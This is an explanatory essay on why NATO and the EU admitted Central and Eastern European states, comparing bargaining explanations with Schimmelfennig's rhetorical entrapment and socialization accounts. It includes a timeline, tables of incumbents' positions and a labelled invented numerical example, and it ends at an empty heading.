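# Rhetorical entrapment and socialization as explanations of NATO and EU enlargement

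## The two clubs, the candidates and what has to be explained

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 states: the United States, Canada and 30 European countries. The European Union (EU) is an economic and political union of 27 European states that share a market, a budget and a large body of common law. Until November 1993 it was called the European Community (EC). Both organisations developed in Western Europe during the Cold War, and neither had a communist member. Between 1989 and 1991, communist rule collapsed across Central and Eastern Europe, and the new governments asked to join. NATO and the EU each admitted the same ten of these countries between 1999 and 2007.

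Political scientists have long argued about why NATO and the EU admitted new members. Many existing members (the incumbents) expected to lose money, influence or safety through enlargement, and both organisations had looser partnerships to offer the candidates. Some scholars think interests, power and compensation are enough to explain enlargement. Others think the incumbents had talked for decades about a free and united Europe and could not refuse democratic candidates without disgracing themselves, which is called rhetorical entrapment. A third group credits socialization, arguing that the candidates had learned the values of the organisations they wanted to join and that the members admitted them as states like themselves.

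### What membership gives and who can refuse it

NATO's central benefit is the promise in Article 5 of the 1949 *North Atlantic Treaty* that members will treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Each must then assist with "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. This wording leaves governments more room than people often suppose, but American nuclear weapons back the promise. EU membership gives a state votes in the making of EU law, access to the whole market for its goods, firms and workers, and a claim on the common budget. In the 1990s about 80 percent of that budget went to the Common Agricultural Policy, which supports farmers, and to the structural policies, which support poorer regions. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig gives this figure in *The Community Trap*, a 2001 article to which much of the later literature responds.

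Economists would call both organisations clubs, meaning groups that choose their members and can keep their benefits from outsiders. Schimmelfennig's *NATO's Enlargement to the East*, a research report on the alliance's first post-communist admissions, explains why a club's size matters to its existing members. Nuclear deterrence protects a seventeenth member without taking anything from the other sixteen, but a division defending Poland cannot defend Italy on the same day. Farm subsidies are limited in the same way, since money paid to one member's farmers cannot also go to another's.

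Existing members therefore have reason to want a say over each newcomer, and the admission rules give each of them a veto. Under Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the members may, "by unanimous agreement", invite any other European state that can further the treaty's principles and contribute to the security of the area. The preamble names those principles as democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law, although Portugal was a dictatorship when it signed as a founding member. No European democracy has a right to an invitation. The members write each admission into a protocol, which each of them must ratify by its own constitutional procedure. In the United States, this requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

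The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, set even fewer conditions for membership. Under Article 237, in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* (an archive copy of the original), "Any European State may apply". The Council, where the member governments sit, decided unanimously after hearing the Commission, the Community's executive, and all the members had to ratify the accession agreement. The Single European Act of 1986 gave the European Parliament a vote on accession, as the amended text in the treaty collection of the British foreign ministry, the FCDO, records. After the Amsterdam revision, the consolidated treaty (European Union, 1997) allowed only European states that respect the Union's founding principles, among them democracy and human rights, to apply. Under today's Article 49 (European Union, 2016), an applicant must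 respect the Union's values and be committed to promoting them, and the Council must also take account of any conditions that the heads of state and government have agreed. Every revision has kept the requirements for unanimity and ratification by all members.

Those conditions are the Copenhagen criteria. In June 1993 the European Council (1993), the summit of heads of state and government, agreed in Copenhagen that the Central and Eastern European countries with treaty ties to the Community "that so desire shall become members". A candidate would need:

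- stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities;
- a functioning market economy that can withstand competition inside the Union;
- the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the aims of political, economic and monetary union.

The leaders also listed one consideration that no candidate can meet by its own efforts, the Union's "capacity to absorb new members". A member state that disliked enlargement could cite it without departing from the agreed language. The clause is therefore a possible objection to the claim that the promise left reluctant governments no respectable way to avoid enlargement.

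A member government has many chances to refuse a candidate, because negotiators divide EU law into chapters and the members must agree unanimously to open and to close each one. Montenegro began its talks in 2012. It was still closing chapters on 19 November 2026, when it closed those on taxation and regional policy, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026).

### The sequence of events

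Both clubs offered something short of membership. The EC offered association, a treaty tie that gives trade access but no votes. Heads of government worked out the idea for the post-communist countries at a meeting in Dublin in April 1990. According to a record of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 1994), it consisted of phased movement towards free trade, continuing economic aid and regular political dialogue. NATO offered the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation without a defence guarantee.

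| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1991 | Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia sign association agreements with the EC |
| June 1993 | The European Council in Copenhagen promises membership and sets the criteria |
| January 1994 | NATO launches the Partnership for Peace |
| March–April 1994 | Hungary and Poland apply to join the EU |
| July 1997 | NATO's Madrid summit invites the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland |
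| March 1998 | The EU opens accession talks with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia |
| March 1999 | The three countries invited at Madrid join NATO |
| February 2000 | The EU opens talks with Bulgaria, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia |
| March 2004 | Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia join NATO |
| May 2004 | The Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia join the EU, with Cyprus and Malta |
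| January 2007 | Bulgaria and Romania join the EU |

The order of events is odd, because the leaders at Copenhagen promised membership nine months before any of these countries formally applied. Hungary applied on 31 March 1994 and Poland on 5 April, according to ITCILO, the training centre of the International Labour Organization. The candidates had been pressing for membership since 1990, however, so the leaders were responding to a demand.

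Since 2007, Croatia has joined the EU (2013) and the United Kingdom has left it (2020). NATO's most recent members are Finland and Sweden. Montenegro, a NATO member since 2017, is the candidate closest to joining the EU. In November 2026 the Commission expected that its accession talks could end that year, and Reuters' *Montenegro could sign accession treaty with EU in June 2027* (2026) gives 2028 as the country's own target for joining. In early December The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026) still listed Montenegro among the states in negotiation, with Albania, Moldova and Ukraine.

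### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Why did the clubs enlarge?" covers at least four questions, and evidence that answers one of them may have no bearing on the rest.

The candidates' decision to apply is the easiest to explain, and doing so doesn't require a theory of norms, as Poland's case shows. Their region was unstable, the other security organisations were weak, and most of them did between 40 and 65 percent of their trade with the EU.

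The hard question is why the incumbents agreed to enlargement in principle, and most of the dispute between bargaining and entrapment accounts is about this. Each of them could have refused, and several had material reasons to, but none did.

A theory also has to explain which candidates went first, since it may account for the decision to enlarge but predict the wrong first group, or the reverse. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland were in the first group for both clubs, while Estonia and Slovenia were in the first group only for the EU. NATO put off Slovenia, the wealthiest candidate, and Romania, one of the largest. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties, gave Lithuania the same ratings as the five states that began EU talks in 1998, but the Commission left Lithuania out, chiefly because of its weaker economy.

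The terms of entry are another separate question. NATO's members decided that the newcomers would pay for most of the modernisation of their own forces and that allies would not permanently station troops on their soil. EU candidates had to accept the whole body of existing EU law. Hard bargaining over such terms is good evidence that existing members look after their interests, but it is poor evidence against entrapment, because a government that can no longer refuse admission may well bargain all the harder over the terms.

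### Norms, identity, legitimacy and conditionality

A norm is a shared expectation about how the members of a group ought to behave or, for admissions, about what sort of state ought to belong. It can differ from the written rule and from what any government privately wants. *Beyond identity* (Thomas, 2017) uses the Community's archives to show how much these can differ. In 1957 the negotiators had in front of them the membership clause of an earlier, abandoned treaty, which reserved entry for states that guaranteed human rights, but they left that condition out. Two years later the Commission was recommending association or full membership for any willing state in a group that included Portugal, still a dictatorship. On Thomas's reading, the working norm was that a member had to be European and not communist.

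That changed without an amendment to the treaty. In December 1961 a committee of the Community's parliamentary assembly adopted a report by Willi Birkelbach that made democratic government a condition of membership. Birkelbach was a German social democrat whom the Nazis had imprisoned. France and West Germany favoured bringing in Franco's Spain, but according to Thomas neither government criticised the report in public or in private. Respect for human rights became part of the norm during the 1970s, so the political half of the Copenhagen criteria mostly put into words what members had taken for granted for some fifteen years.

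This history both supports and complicates the entrapment account. The standard was older than the candidates' appeals to it, but Thomas objects that Schimmelfennig treats the equation of "European" with "liberal democracy" as fixed. He also objects that Schimmelfennig combines leaders' values, shared norms and formal rules into one "collective identity", so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

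In this literature, a group's identity is what it takes itself to be, for example a community of liberal democracies rather than a customs union. An aim or action is legitimate when the group's own values and rules can justify it. The French government used its veto in the association talks to protect its beef farmers, but few people would have accepted protecting them as a legitimate reason to keep a democracy out of Europe.

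Conditionality means offering membership or another reward in return for meeting stated conditions, and the Copenhagen criteria are the standard example. It may explain why candidates reformed, but not why existing members offered them so large a reward.

### Two ways of explaining a decision

Rationalist explanations assume that states know what they want, chiefly wealth and security, and choose whichever option gets them most of it. Schimmelfennig infers that a club will admit a candidate only if each existing member expects a net gain from doing so, and a bigger gain than any arrangement short of membership would bring. If some members would lose, the winners must compensate them or credibly threaten to go on without them.

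Constructivist explanations, which Schimmelfennig calls "sociological", hold that a community's norms and identity shape what its members take their interests to be and what they regard as appropriate. On this view, a liberal community will admit a neighbour that has become reliably liberal. Rationalists treat shared values as at most a necessary condition of admission, whereas constructivists treat them as necessary and sufficient. Entrapment combines elements of both by assuming that governments are self-interested but that norms prevent them from pressing their interests openly.

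At the Madrid summit the Czech deputy foreign minister, Vondra, asked a group of American senators why NATO had chosen his country. A member of one of the candidates' delegations later told Schimmelfennig what the senators said. They began with "We like you, we think you like us" and ended by complaining that the candidates had talked at them for so long that they could not do otherwise. This is one interviewee's memory of a remark that was probably half a joke, but the senators' answer contains both a constructivist explanation and a rhetorical one, and they mentioned neither security nor money.

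### Why go further than partnership?

The association agreements suited the incumbents. They freed trade in most industrial goods, but the EC opened up less in agriculture, textiles, coal, iron and steel, the sectors where the candidates could compete. Votes, farm subsidies and regional aid were reserved for members, and the agreements mentioned membership only as the associated countries' own objective. The candidates accepted these terms because they had little bargaining power. Trade with them made up, on average, no more than about 5 percent of the members' external trade. Full membership looked expensive by comparison. According to the estimates that Schimmelfennig collects, the EU budget would have had to grow by between 20 percent and two-thirds if policies stayed the same.

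The contrast between partnership and membership is starker for NATO than for the EU. The Partnership for Peace let the allies work with the candidates' armies, and use them in peacekeeping, without extending Article 5 to an unstable region or provoking Russia. Stephen Walt, a leading realist scholar of alliances, concluded in 1997 that the partnership was preferable to expansion.

Enlargement is a puzzle only if partnership would have gone on giving the incumbents what they needed. At Copenhagen the incumbents' leaders declared that "Peace and security in Europe depend on the success" of the candidates' reforms. A government that believed this, and also believed that only the prospect of membership would keep the reforms going, had a selfish reason to promise membership. Schimmelfennig doubts both beliefs. He argues that reformers in Warsaw or Budapest wanted stability for their own sake,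 so they could not credibly threaten chaos, and that the EU had so far shielded itself well enough from trouble in the East.

A different objection to the budget estimates is that the members could rewrite the expensive policies before the newcomers arrived. The order of events supports Schimmelfennig. Accession talks opened in March 1998, when the members had not yet settled the reforms and nobody could calculate the cost. Governments that are guarding their money do not usually commit themselves before they know the price. Each government, though, kept its veto until the accession treaties came up for ratification, so agreeing to open talks was a weaker commitment than it seems.

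## What bargaining theories predict

A bargaining explanation has to begin with what each government stood to gain or lose from enlargement, because if existing members gained, their consent needs no special explanation. Real Instituto Elcano's *The Three Logics of EU Enlargement* describes this logic as one in which members pursue their own share of the gains even if that leaves the club as a whole worse off.

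The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik developed the best-known version, which he calls liberal intergovernmentalism. He explains the major decisions in European integration in three steps. Governments first form preferences, mainly from their economic ties abroad and the interests of domestic producers. They then bargain, and those that need the agreement least gain the most from it. Finally, they choose common institutions. Schimmelfennig used this theory as his baseline because he considered it the most promising rationalist account. He concluded that it explains what most governments wanted and why they settled on association, but not why they later offered membership.

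### Who wanted enlargement, and what they expected from it

Schimmelfennig sorted the governments by their positions on two questions: whether the EU should commit early to enlargement, and whether the first round of talks should include only a few Central European candidates or all the candidates. The table combines his classification with his trade figures and the governments' motives as he describes them. The export column shows each country's share of all EU exports to Central and Eastern Europe.

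| Incumbent | Early commitment | First round | Exports (%) | EU output (%) | Main stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | driver | limited | 41.2 | 27.4 | trade, stable neighbours |
| Austria | driver | limited | 8.8 | 2.7 | trade, stable neighbours |
| Finland | driver | limited | 3.1 | 1.5 | trade, stable neighbours |
| Sweden | driver | inclusive | 3.1 | 2.9 | stable neighbours, the Baltic states |
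| Denmark | driver | inclusive | 2.0 | 2.0 | stable neighbours, the Baltic states |
| Britain | driver | inclusive | 5.6 | 13.4 | a wider and looser Union |
| Netherlands | brakeman | limited | 4.5 | 4.6 | little to gain or lose |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | brakemen | limited | 3.8 | 3.3 | little to gain or lose |
| Italy | brakeman | inclusive | 16.1 | 14.1 | competing industries, attention to the Mediterranean |
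| Greece | brakeman | inclusive | 1.4 | 1.4 | competing industries, EU funds, Cyprus |
| France | brakeman | inclusive | 7.4 | 17.8 | influence lost to Germany |
| Spain | brakeman | inclusive | 2.0 | 6.8 | competing industries, EU funds |
| Ireland | brakeman | inclusive | 0.6 | 0.8 | competing industries, EU funds |
| Portugal | brakeman | inclusive | 0.2 | 1.3 | competing industries, EU funds |

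The three countries that exported far more to the region than their economic weight would suggest were all drivers. Five exported far less, and four of those were brakemen. The trade figures are for 1996, so they can only roughly indicate what governments expected when they met in Copenhagen in 1993. Austria, Finland and Sweden had no vote there because they joined in 1995, so the drivers among the EC's twelve members were Britain, Denmark and Germany.

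Farming accounts for much of the expected cost of enlargement. Schimmelfennig takes his figures from the agricultural economist Stefan Tangermann. The candidates' combined economic output was only 3 percent of the EU's, but they had 44 percent as much productive land and 30 percent as much farm output. Tangermann expected that farm output to grow, since EU farm payments would encourage the new members' farmers to produce more. The candidates were also poor enough to qualify for large amounts of regional aid. The incumbents could either pay for this with a much larger budget or cut existing policies. Cuts would hurt Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland most, because they benefited most from the budget.

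Trade and money don't explain every position. Britain was neither close to the region nor a big exporter to it, and observers usually attribute its enthusiasm to the Conservative governments' hope that a larger Community would integrate less. France feared that the new members would vote with Germany, and Italy worried that the EU would turn away from the Mediterranean. So for three of the four largest members Schimmelfennig has to add a geopolitical or ideological motive, which makes it easier to fit the theory to any position a government might have taken. His argument only requires the motives to be self-interested, though, and these still are.

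### Why association looked like the end of the road

Three of the twelve member states were drivers of enlargement, and admitting new members required unanimity, so enlargement could go ahead only if something changed the brakemen's calculations. According to Schimmelfennig, this would take either side payments or a threat of exclusion. Side payments would work if they fully covered the losers' losses and cost the winners less than they gained from enlargement. A threat would work if the losers believed it and expected to lose more from exclusion than from enlargement.

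The candidates could not make credible threats. They depended on trade with the EU far more than it depended on trade with them, and investment and aid flowed almost entirely from West to East. A candidate that closed its market in protest would have hurt itself more than the EU.

Germany was far stronger, but it couldn't make a credible threat either. The region accounted for about 9 percent of its total trade, and its EU partners for well over 50 percent. French and Spanish ministers had no reason to believe that Germany would leave its partners to form a northern and central European union with Poland and Hungary. In NATO, the United States had far more to offer or withhold, so this part of the argument doesn't apply there directly.

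Schimmelfennig finds no side payments before accession talks opened in 1998. The Commission had published *Agenda 2000*, a plan for reforming farm and regional spending, in the summer of 1997. But the governments that paid most into the EU budget fought any increase in the spending limit, so the brakemen, the member states reluctant to enlarge, had little reason to expect generous compensation.

He describes the result as a suasion game, in which one side does best by cooperating whatever the other side does, and the other side can take advantage of this. The candidates preferred membership to association and association to nothing, so they would accept association if the brakemen offered only that. The drivers were in the same position. Knowing this, the brakemen had no reason to offer more. Association was therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing course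 alone. It opened eastern markets to German exporters while protecting Portuguese textile firms and Spanish farmers.

The early negotiations largely fit this account. In 1990 the EC proposed agreements that did not mention membership. Portugal blocked freer trade in textiles, and Spain blocked a deal on steel. Italy delayed the opening of association talks with Slovenia for almost a year over Italian property nationalised there in the 1950s. French leaders proposed alternatives to membership, including President Mitterrand's "European Confederation", and others suggested a "membership light" without the expensive policies. These governments were evidently willing to obstruct the candidates openly to protect narrow interests, which makes it harder to attribute their later consent to membership to politeness.

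In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) still treat association as the outcome a purely rationalist account would suggest. They add that several scholars disagree, including Christina Schneider and Milada Anna Vachudova.

### The argument that membership paid

Moravcsik and Vachudova (2003), in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, find the EU's decision to enlarge easy to explain. They argue that the incumbents' leaders promoted enlargement because they believed it would serve their countries' long-term economic and geopolitical interests, and that the candidates were willing to accept hard terms because they would gain even more.

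Bargaining theories predict that the more a country gains from an agreement compared with having none, the more it will concede to get it. In the 1950s, the Dutch foreign minister first proposed the customs union that became the EC's core. The Netherlands stood to gain the most from it per person and had to make the largest concessions. France got almost everything it wanted because the other governments thought it might refuse to ratify. On this view, the Central and Eastern European candidates accepted all of EU law, including some rules that suited them poorly, because they had a lot to gain from joining.

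Moravcsik and Vachudova answer Schimmelfennig mainly by arguing that enlargement would affect the incumbents only modestly and benefit them on balance. The ten prospective members' combined economies equalled 3 to 5 percent of the existing EU's, roughly the ratio of Mexico's economy to that of the United States. The new members would add 100 million consumers to the market. One study put the long-term gain at about €10 billion for the fifteen incumbents and €23 billion to €50 billion for the newcomers. Industrial trade was already almost free and had done little damage to western steel or textile firms. Moravcsik and Vachudova also expected stable neighbours to make nationalist conflict less likely and illegal immigration easier to manage.

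The figures for the gains come from a 1997 study by the economists Richard Baldwin, Joseph Francois and Richard Portes. Schimmelfennig cites the same study for the cost to the budget. The two sides therefore disagree less about the figures than about which ones mattered to governments.

There are two problems with relying on the €10 billion. First, it is a total for fifteen countries, each with a veto. Portugal could lose even if the EU as a whole gained, and a purely self-interested Portuguese government would then veto enlargement. Second, the figure has to be compared with what association already provided. If industrial trade was nearly free before accession, western exporters already had much of what they wanted, and any further benefits had to come from elsewhere, such as investors' confidence or political stability. Moravcsik and Vachudova mention stability, and their argument probably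 depends on it more than on the trade gains.

They accept that idealism had "a supporting role", but they think it flourishes when it requires little sacrifice. Liberal principles may therefore have tipped the decision in a case where the sacrifice was small, but this view suggests that they would count for less if it were large.

Moravcsik and Vachudova also expect newcomers to become much stronger once they have votes, which makes the brakemen's consent harder to explain. Britain joined in 1973 on poor terms, and when it called a referendum on leaving two years later, France and Germany set up regional funding that benefited it. Greece, Spain, Portugal and Ireland later obtained large transfers, which at their height amounted to 8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in Portugal. A Spanish minister in the 1990s could expect Poland to do the same, so strict entry terms would reduce the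 cost of enlargement only for a while.

### Making the newcomers pay

In *Conflict, Negotiation and European Union Enlargement* (2009), Schneider argues that because every member must agree to enlargement, one has to explain why no member vetoed it, as well as show that it brought gains overall. In her account, governments redistributed the gains until the reluctant members agreed. Either the candidates could accept restricted rights for some years, or the members that gained most could pay the reluctant ones.

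She illustrates both with the enlargement of 1986, when Spain and Portugal joined. Spain had 17,000 fishing boats, more than all the members put together, and France and Ireland feared for their own fleets. French and Irish patrol boats fired on Spanish trawlers that were fishing illegally, and Spanish fishermen burned foreign lorries. France and Ireland made clear that they would hold up accession until they had a solution. Spain eventually agreed to wait between seven and ten years before fully entering the common fisheries policy. Greece worried that two more poor members would take some of its regional aid. Germany raised its contribution to the budget, which helped finance the Integrated Mediterranean Programmes, and Greece benefited most from them.

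Governments favor temporary restrictions because they care more about the next few years than about the distant future. A restriction that postpones the costs of enlargement while the benefits begin at once makes the deal more attractive to a government facing an election. A temporary restriction is also less painful for the candidate than permanent second-class membership. Schneider (2007) had already set out this logic as a game-theoretic model in *Enlargement processes and distributional conflicts*. In the model, restrictions on newcomers allow a club with very different members to expand without leaving any of them worse off.

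The terms for the Central and Eastern European countries followed the same pattern. Moravcsik and Vachudova report that:

- the EU capped transfers to each new member at 4 percent of its GDP;
- farmers in the new member states would at first receive lower payments than those in the old ones;
- citizens of the new member states could have to wait up to seven years for the right to work anywhere in the EU.

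Pluemper and Schneider (2007), in *Discriminatory EU Membership and the Redistribution of Enlargement Gains*, connect these terms to the members most likely to lose, which were those that received large EU transfers and those close to candidates with much higher unemployment.

The restriction on workers fits the bargaining explanation less well than the limits on farm and regional money. Germany and Austria, which were drivers of enlargement, demanded the restriction because their workers feared an influx of cheaper labour. Most other members were ready to open their labour markets at once. The limits on money protected poorer brakemen such as Spain and Portugal, while the long wait for workers did nothing for them and helped the German and Austrian governments with their own voters.

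Schneider and Schimmelfennig also disagree about who loses from enlargement. Schimmelfennig treats several brakemen as countries that would have been worse off with enlargement than with association. Schneider argues that enlargement need not create absolute losers, and that much of the conflict is between members that gain a lot and members that gain less. If she is right, a reluctant government may use its veto mainly to get a better deal. In an endorsement that Schneider reproduces on her website, Schimmelfennig wrote that her analysis "adds a missing piece to the enlargement puzzle". Endorsements are usually favorable, but the two accounts can both be partly true, since hers is strongest on the terms of entry and his concerns the decision to make an offer.

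### An illustration with invented numbers

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on who bears the losses. Suppose a club has one driver and two brakemen, and one candidate wants to join. Compared with association, full membership would be worth +3 to the driver, +5 to the candidate and −3 to each brakeman. These numbers are made up for illustration.

The driver gains 3 and the brakemen together lose 6, so the driver could compensate them for only half of their loss even if it gave away its entire gain. Schimmelfennig has this situation in mind when he looks for side payments from the drivers and finds none large enough.

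The sum changes once the candidate contributes. Suppose it gives up 4 by accepting phased terms, and the driver pays 2.

| | Full membership, no compensation | Candidate's concession | Driver's payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | +3 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Candidate | +5 | −4 | 0 | +1 |
| Brakeman A | −3 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Brakeman B | −3 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Everyone can now accept the deal. The brakemen are back at zero, where association had left them, so they lose nothing by agreeing. A slightly larger payment would give them a reason to agree, and it could come from the 2 units that the driver and the candidate together still hold. The driver and the candidate could also split the payment differently. The driver won't pay more than 3, so the candidate has to give up at least 3, and it won't give up more than 5. Within that range, the split depends on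 how badly each of them wants the deal.

If each brakeman lost only 1, the driver could compensate them both and still keep 1, and the candidate wouldn't have to concede anything. This is closer to how Moravcsik and Vachudova see enlargement.

The driver could also win the brakemen's consent without payment by threatening to exclude them. Suppose it could found a new club with the candidate, and each brakeman would lose 4 if left out. Both brakemen would rather admit the candidate to the old club and lose 3. But if the driver would lose 10 by leaving the old club, neither brakeman would believe the threat. Germany was in roughly this position.

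The table assumes that the brakemen receive whatever the candidate gives up. This is reasonable for farm and regional money, because limiting the newcomers' share leaves that money with the old recipients. It doesn't hold for the restriction on workers. If the candidate's whole concession of 4 went to the driver, the driver would have 7 and would need to hand over 6. The deal would still be possible in principle, but it would require a large payment from the driver, and Germany and the other main contributors were resisting higher spending in 1997.

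### Security as an interest

Governments may also enlarge a club because they fear what will happen outside it. Lars Skålnes (2005) explained the eastern enlargement mainly by geopolitics. In a book of the same year, Vachudova treated enlargement as the EU's most effective foreign policy instrument. In *EU Leverage and National Interests in the Balkans* (2014), she applied the idea to the Western Balkans, arguing that the risk of instability there made enlargement especially beneficial to EU members.

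This version has an advantage over the purely economic ones, because a government can value peace in its neighbourhood even if its farmers lose money. It also fits the leaders' statement at Copenhagen that peace depended on the candidates' reforms. Schimmelfennig objects that the EU put the most stable candidates first in line and the countries that exported instability last. One might expect the reverse if the purpose was to calm dangerous places. Vachudova could reply that the offer has its effect while a candidate is still reforming to get in.

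### What would tell the explanations apart

The timing of compensation is one test. If side payments won the brakemen over, they should have received or been firmly promised them before they gave up association as the final goal. The leaders promised membership in 1993, opened talks in 1998 and settled the terms on the movement of workers with several candidates only in 2001. A defender of the bargaining explanation can answer that the brakemen knew from earlier rounds that newcomers always make concessions, and that they kept their vetoes until ratification. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that the brakemen were counting on such terms in 1993 or 1998. Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland did dispute the Commission's claim that the EU could pay for enlargement within the existing budget limit. That could have been an opening bid for compensation, or a way to complain about the cost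 without opposing the candidates.

If the drivers or the candidates covered the brakemen's losses, interests may be enough to explain the brakemen's consent. Germany covered Greece's losses, for example, and Spain covered those of France and Ireland. If some brakemen agreed although they expected to end up worse off than under association, something else must have moved them, for instance the damage to their reputation if they refused. The test depends on what each government expected at the time, since a country can benefit from a decision it expected to lose from.

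Some of the decisions came during or soon after security shocks. Bruegel's *The push-pull between geopolitics and domestic resistance* recounts how Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, used the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 to persuade leaders to stop blocking eastern access to EU markets. That shock led to association but not to an offer of membership. War was under way in the former Yugoslavia when the leaders met in Copenhagen in 1993. The Kosovo war came in the spring of 1999, and that December the EU decided to extend the accession talks to the other five candidates. The opening of the first talks in 1998 is harder to attribute to a shock, because it followed a timetable that the leaders had set in December 1995.

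European Democracy Hub treats the whole enlargement as geopolitical, with members pursuing their own security interests. *Bringing Geopolitics Back In* also gives security a large part in the decision of the early 1990s, but argues that EU leaders thought they would achieve it by extending a community of shared values, much as France and Germany had made peace after 1945. Leaders with either view of security could have given speeches about stability, so the speeches can't show which account is right. The reactions of Portugal and Ireland are more informative, because war in the Balkans threatened them much less than it did Austria and Germany, which already favoured enlargement. If Portugal and Ireland dropped their resistance after such a shock without receiving anything in return, fear for their own security would be a weak explanation.

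## What entrapment and socialization theories claim

Portugal and Ireland might also have stopped resisting because they had no respectable way left to oppose enlargement. Schimmelfennig bases his explanation of the EU's decision on this possibility. He agrees with the bargaining theorists that the brakemen acted from self-interest. In his view their wishes stayed the same, but they had fewer and fewer objections they could decently raise in public. The candidates and the drivers brought this about through rhetorical action, his term for using arguments about shared values to pursue selfish goals.

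Several other scholars also think that values mattered, but they point to sincere belief, a feeling of kinship or promises left over from the Cold War. These explanations sound similar when summarized, but each should leave different evidence in speeches, minutes and memoirs.

### How a government gets trapped

Rhetorical entrapment theory is about governments that Schimmelfennig calls weakly socialized. They share their community's values in general and want the community to uphold them, but those values don't determine what they want on specific issues such as trade in beef or steel. Entrapment depends on this partial commitment, because fully committed governments would admit a democratic neighbour without prompting, and governments with no commitment wouldn't mind being embarrassed for refusing.

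Rhetorical entrapment begins with a public commitment, usually one that was easy to make at the time. During the Cold War, western leaders could speak of a free and united Europe without any risk that Poland would apply. François Mitterrand, who later became the best-known sceptic about enlargement among the EC's leaders, had once called the existing Community "a second-best option" that could not represent all of Europe. Others can quote such a statement years later, whether or not the speaker meant it.

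Then a candidate appears that meets the community's standard of legitimacy, meaning the values and rules it uses to judge its members' aims and conduct. For the EC this meant a European state with a liberal democracy. Hungary could not have used the EC's speeches against it in 1985, when Hungary was still a one-party state, but it could by 1991.

The advocates are candidates and incumbents that want enlargement for their own reasons, so they can easily appeal to common values that support it. They now use shaming, which means exposing the gap between what an actor has professed and what it does. They compare words with deeds, or the treatment of one applicant with that of another. The Central Europeans, for example, pointed out that the EC's agreements with Greece and Turkey in the early 1960s had included a clause on future membership.

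An exposed government has to weigh its interests against its standing. It isn't obvious why its standing should matter so much, since no court could order the EC to admit Poland and no government risked losing an election by opposing it. Voters were not pushing these governments into enlargement. In the Eurobarometer polls of 1992, 1994 and 1996, Hungary and Poland were the only candidates whose admission a majority of respondents supported, and the public in Germany and Austria was among the most sceptical. *Constructing institutional interests* (Fierke and Wiener 1999) cites surveys in which support for NATO enlargement fell between 1996 and 1997 from 61 to 38 percent in Germany, from 56 to 39 percent in France and from 66 to 42 percent in Britain.

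Schimmelfennig offers two reasons why governments care about being caught breaking the community's values. Some sincerely believe in those values, feel ashamed, and change course to ease their conscience. Others care about their reputation because they have to argue with the same partners about other issues. A government that has treated solidarity with Poland as a nuisance will convince fewer people when it appeals to European solidarity to defend its regional funds. Schimmelfennig borrows the social theorist Jon Elster's idea that even a cynical speaker has to seem impartial and consistent. Others soon stop taking a government seriously if it changes its principles with every topic, so even an insincere government has to keep acting as if it meant what it said.

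Entrapped opponents stop objecting to the principle of enlargement, although they haven't changed their minds. They move the fight to trade concessions, budgets and voting rules, where a government can pursue its own interest with less embarrassment. If the theory is right, there should be little debate about the goal but hard bargaining over the details.

Each agreement then becomes a new commitment for advocates to quote. They also keep their requests small, or free of immediate cost, so that refusing one looks like rejecting the whole idea. A rhetorically entrapped government gives way because refusal would contradict its professed commitments, even though its preferences have not changed.

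However, silence is hard to interpret, because governments also keep quiet when they agree, don't care, or expect a plan to fail. Schimmelfennig admits that he has no direct evidence of the arguments' psychological effects, and that the absence of objections is often his best indicator. He adds that leaders' true motives are irrelevant to his analysis, since their words have consequences whether or not they are sincere. Ignoring motives is reasonable when asking whether words can constrain a government, but it doesn't help distinguish a trapped government from one that has come to agree. That would take evidence that the government objected earlier, that it still resists on related matters, and that its ministers complain about the policy in private.

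### What an opponent can reply

A government under this kind of pressure can still dispute the value, discredit the speaker, or deny that the value supports the claim. Schimmelfennig thinks the brakemen tried or could have tried each of these, and that none was good enough.

Opponents of enlargement can hardly dispute a value on which their own membership rests. No French minister could say that democracy had nothing to do with the Community. It is easier for them to invoke another shared value that supports the opposite conclusion. Opponents argued that "widening" the Community would endanger its "deepening", meaning closer integration among existing members. Deepening was a respectable aim with as long a history as pan-European unity. The argument was a good one against Britain, which seemed to prefer a looser Community, but it did not work against Germany or the Commission, which had wanted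 both widening and deepening from the start. So this reply fails when the advocates of enlargement can show that they hold the competing value too.

Discrediting the speaker works only if every prominent speaker has a weakness. Vladimír Mečiar's government in Slovakia and Ion Iliescu's in Romania had doubtful democratic records. But Václav Havel of Czechoslovakia and Lech Wałęsa of Poland had led the opposition to communist rule before they became presidents, so nobody could plausibly call them opportunists about democracy. Advocates with an obvious interest try to play it down to avoid being discredited. Klaus Kinkel, the German foreign minister, told a business magazine in 1997 that Germany's concern for the candidates was not "out of national interest", although Germany exported a lot to them.

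An opponent can still dispute the link between the value and the claim, accepting that the Community is for European democracies but saying that this candidate isn't European, isn't democratic or isn't ready. In the early 1990s the candidates weren't ready. That was a good reason to refuse immediate admission, but the advocates were asking only for a promise of eventual membership, and it was a poor reason to refuse that. Margaret Thatcher, then the British prime minister, conceded in a speech at Aspen in August 1990 that membership would take some time, and asked only that it should be "clearly, openly, and generously on the table".

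The clause about the Union's capacity to absorb new members gave opponents a stronger version of the same reply, which can delay admission for years. But existing members decide whether to reform the Union's budget and institutions, so a government that keeps citing the clause while blocking those reforms can again be accused of inconsistency.

### When the trap should work

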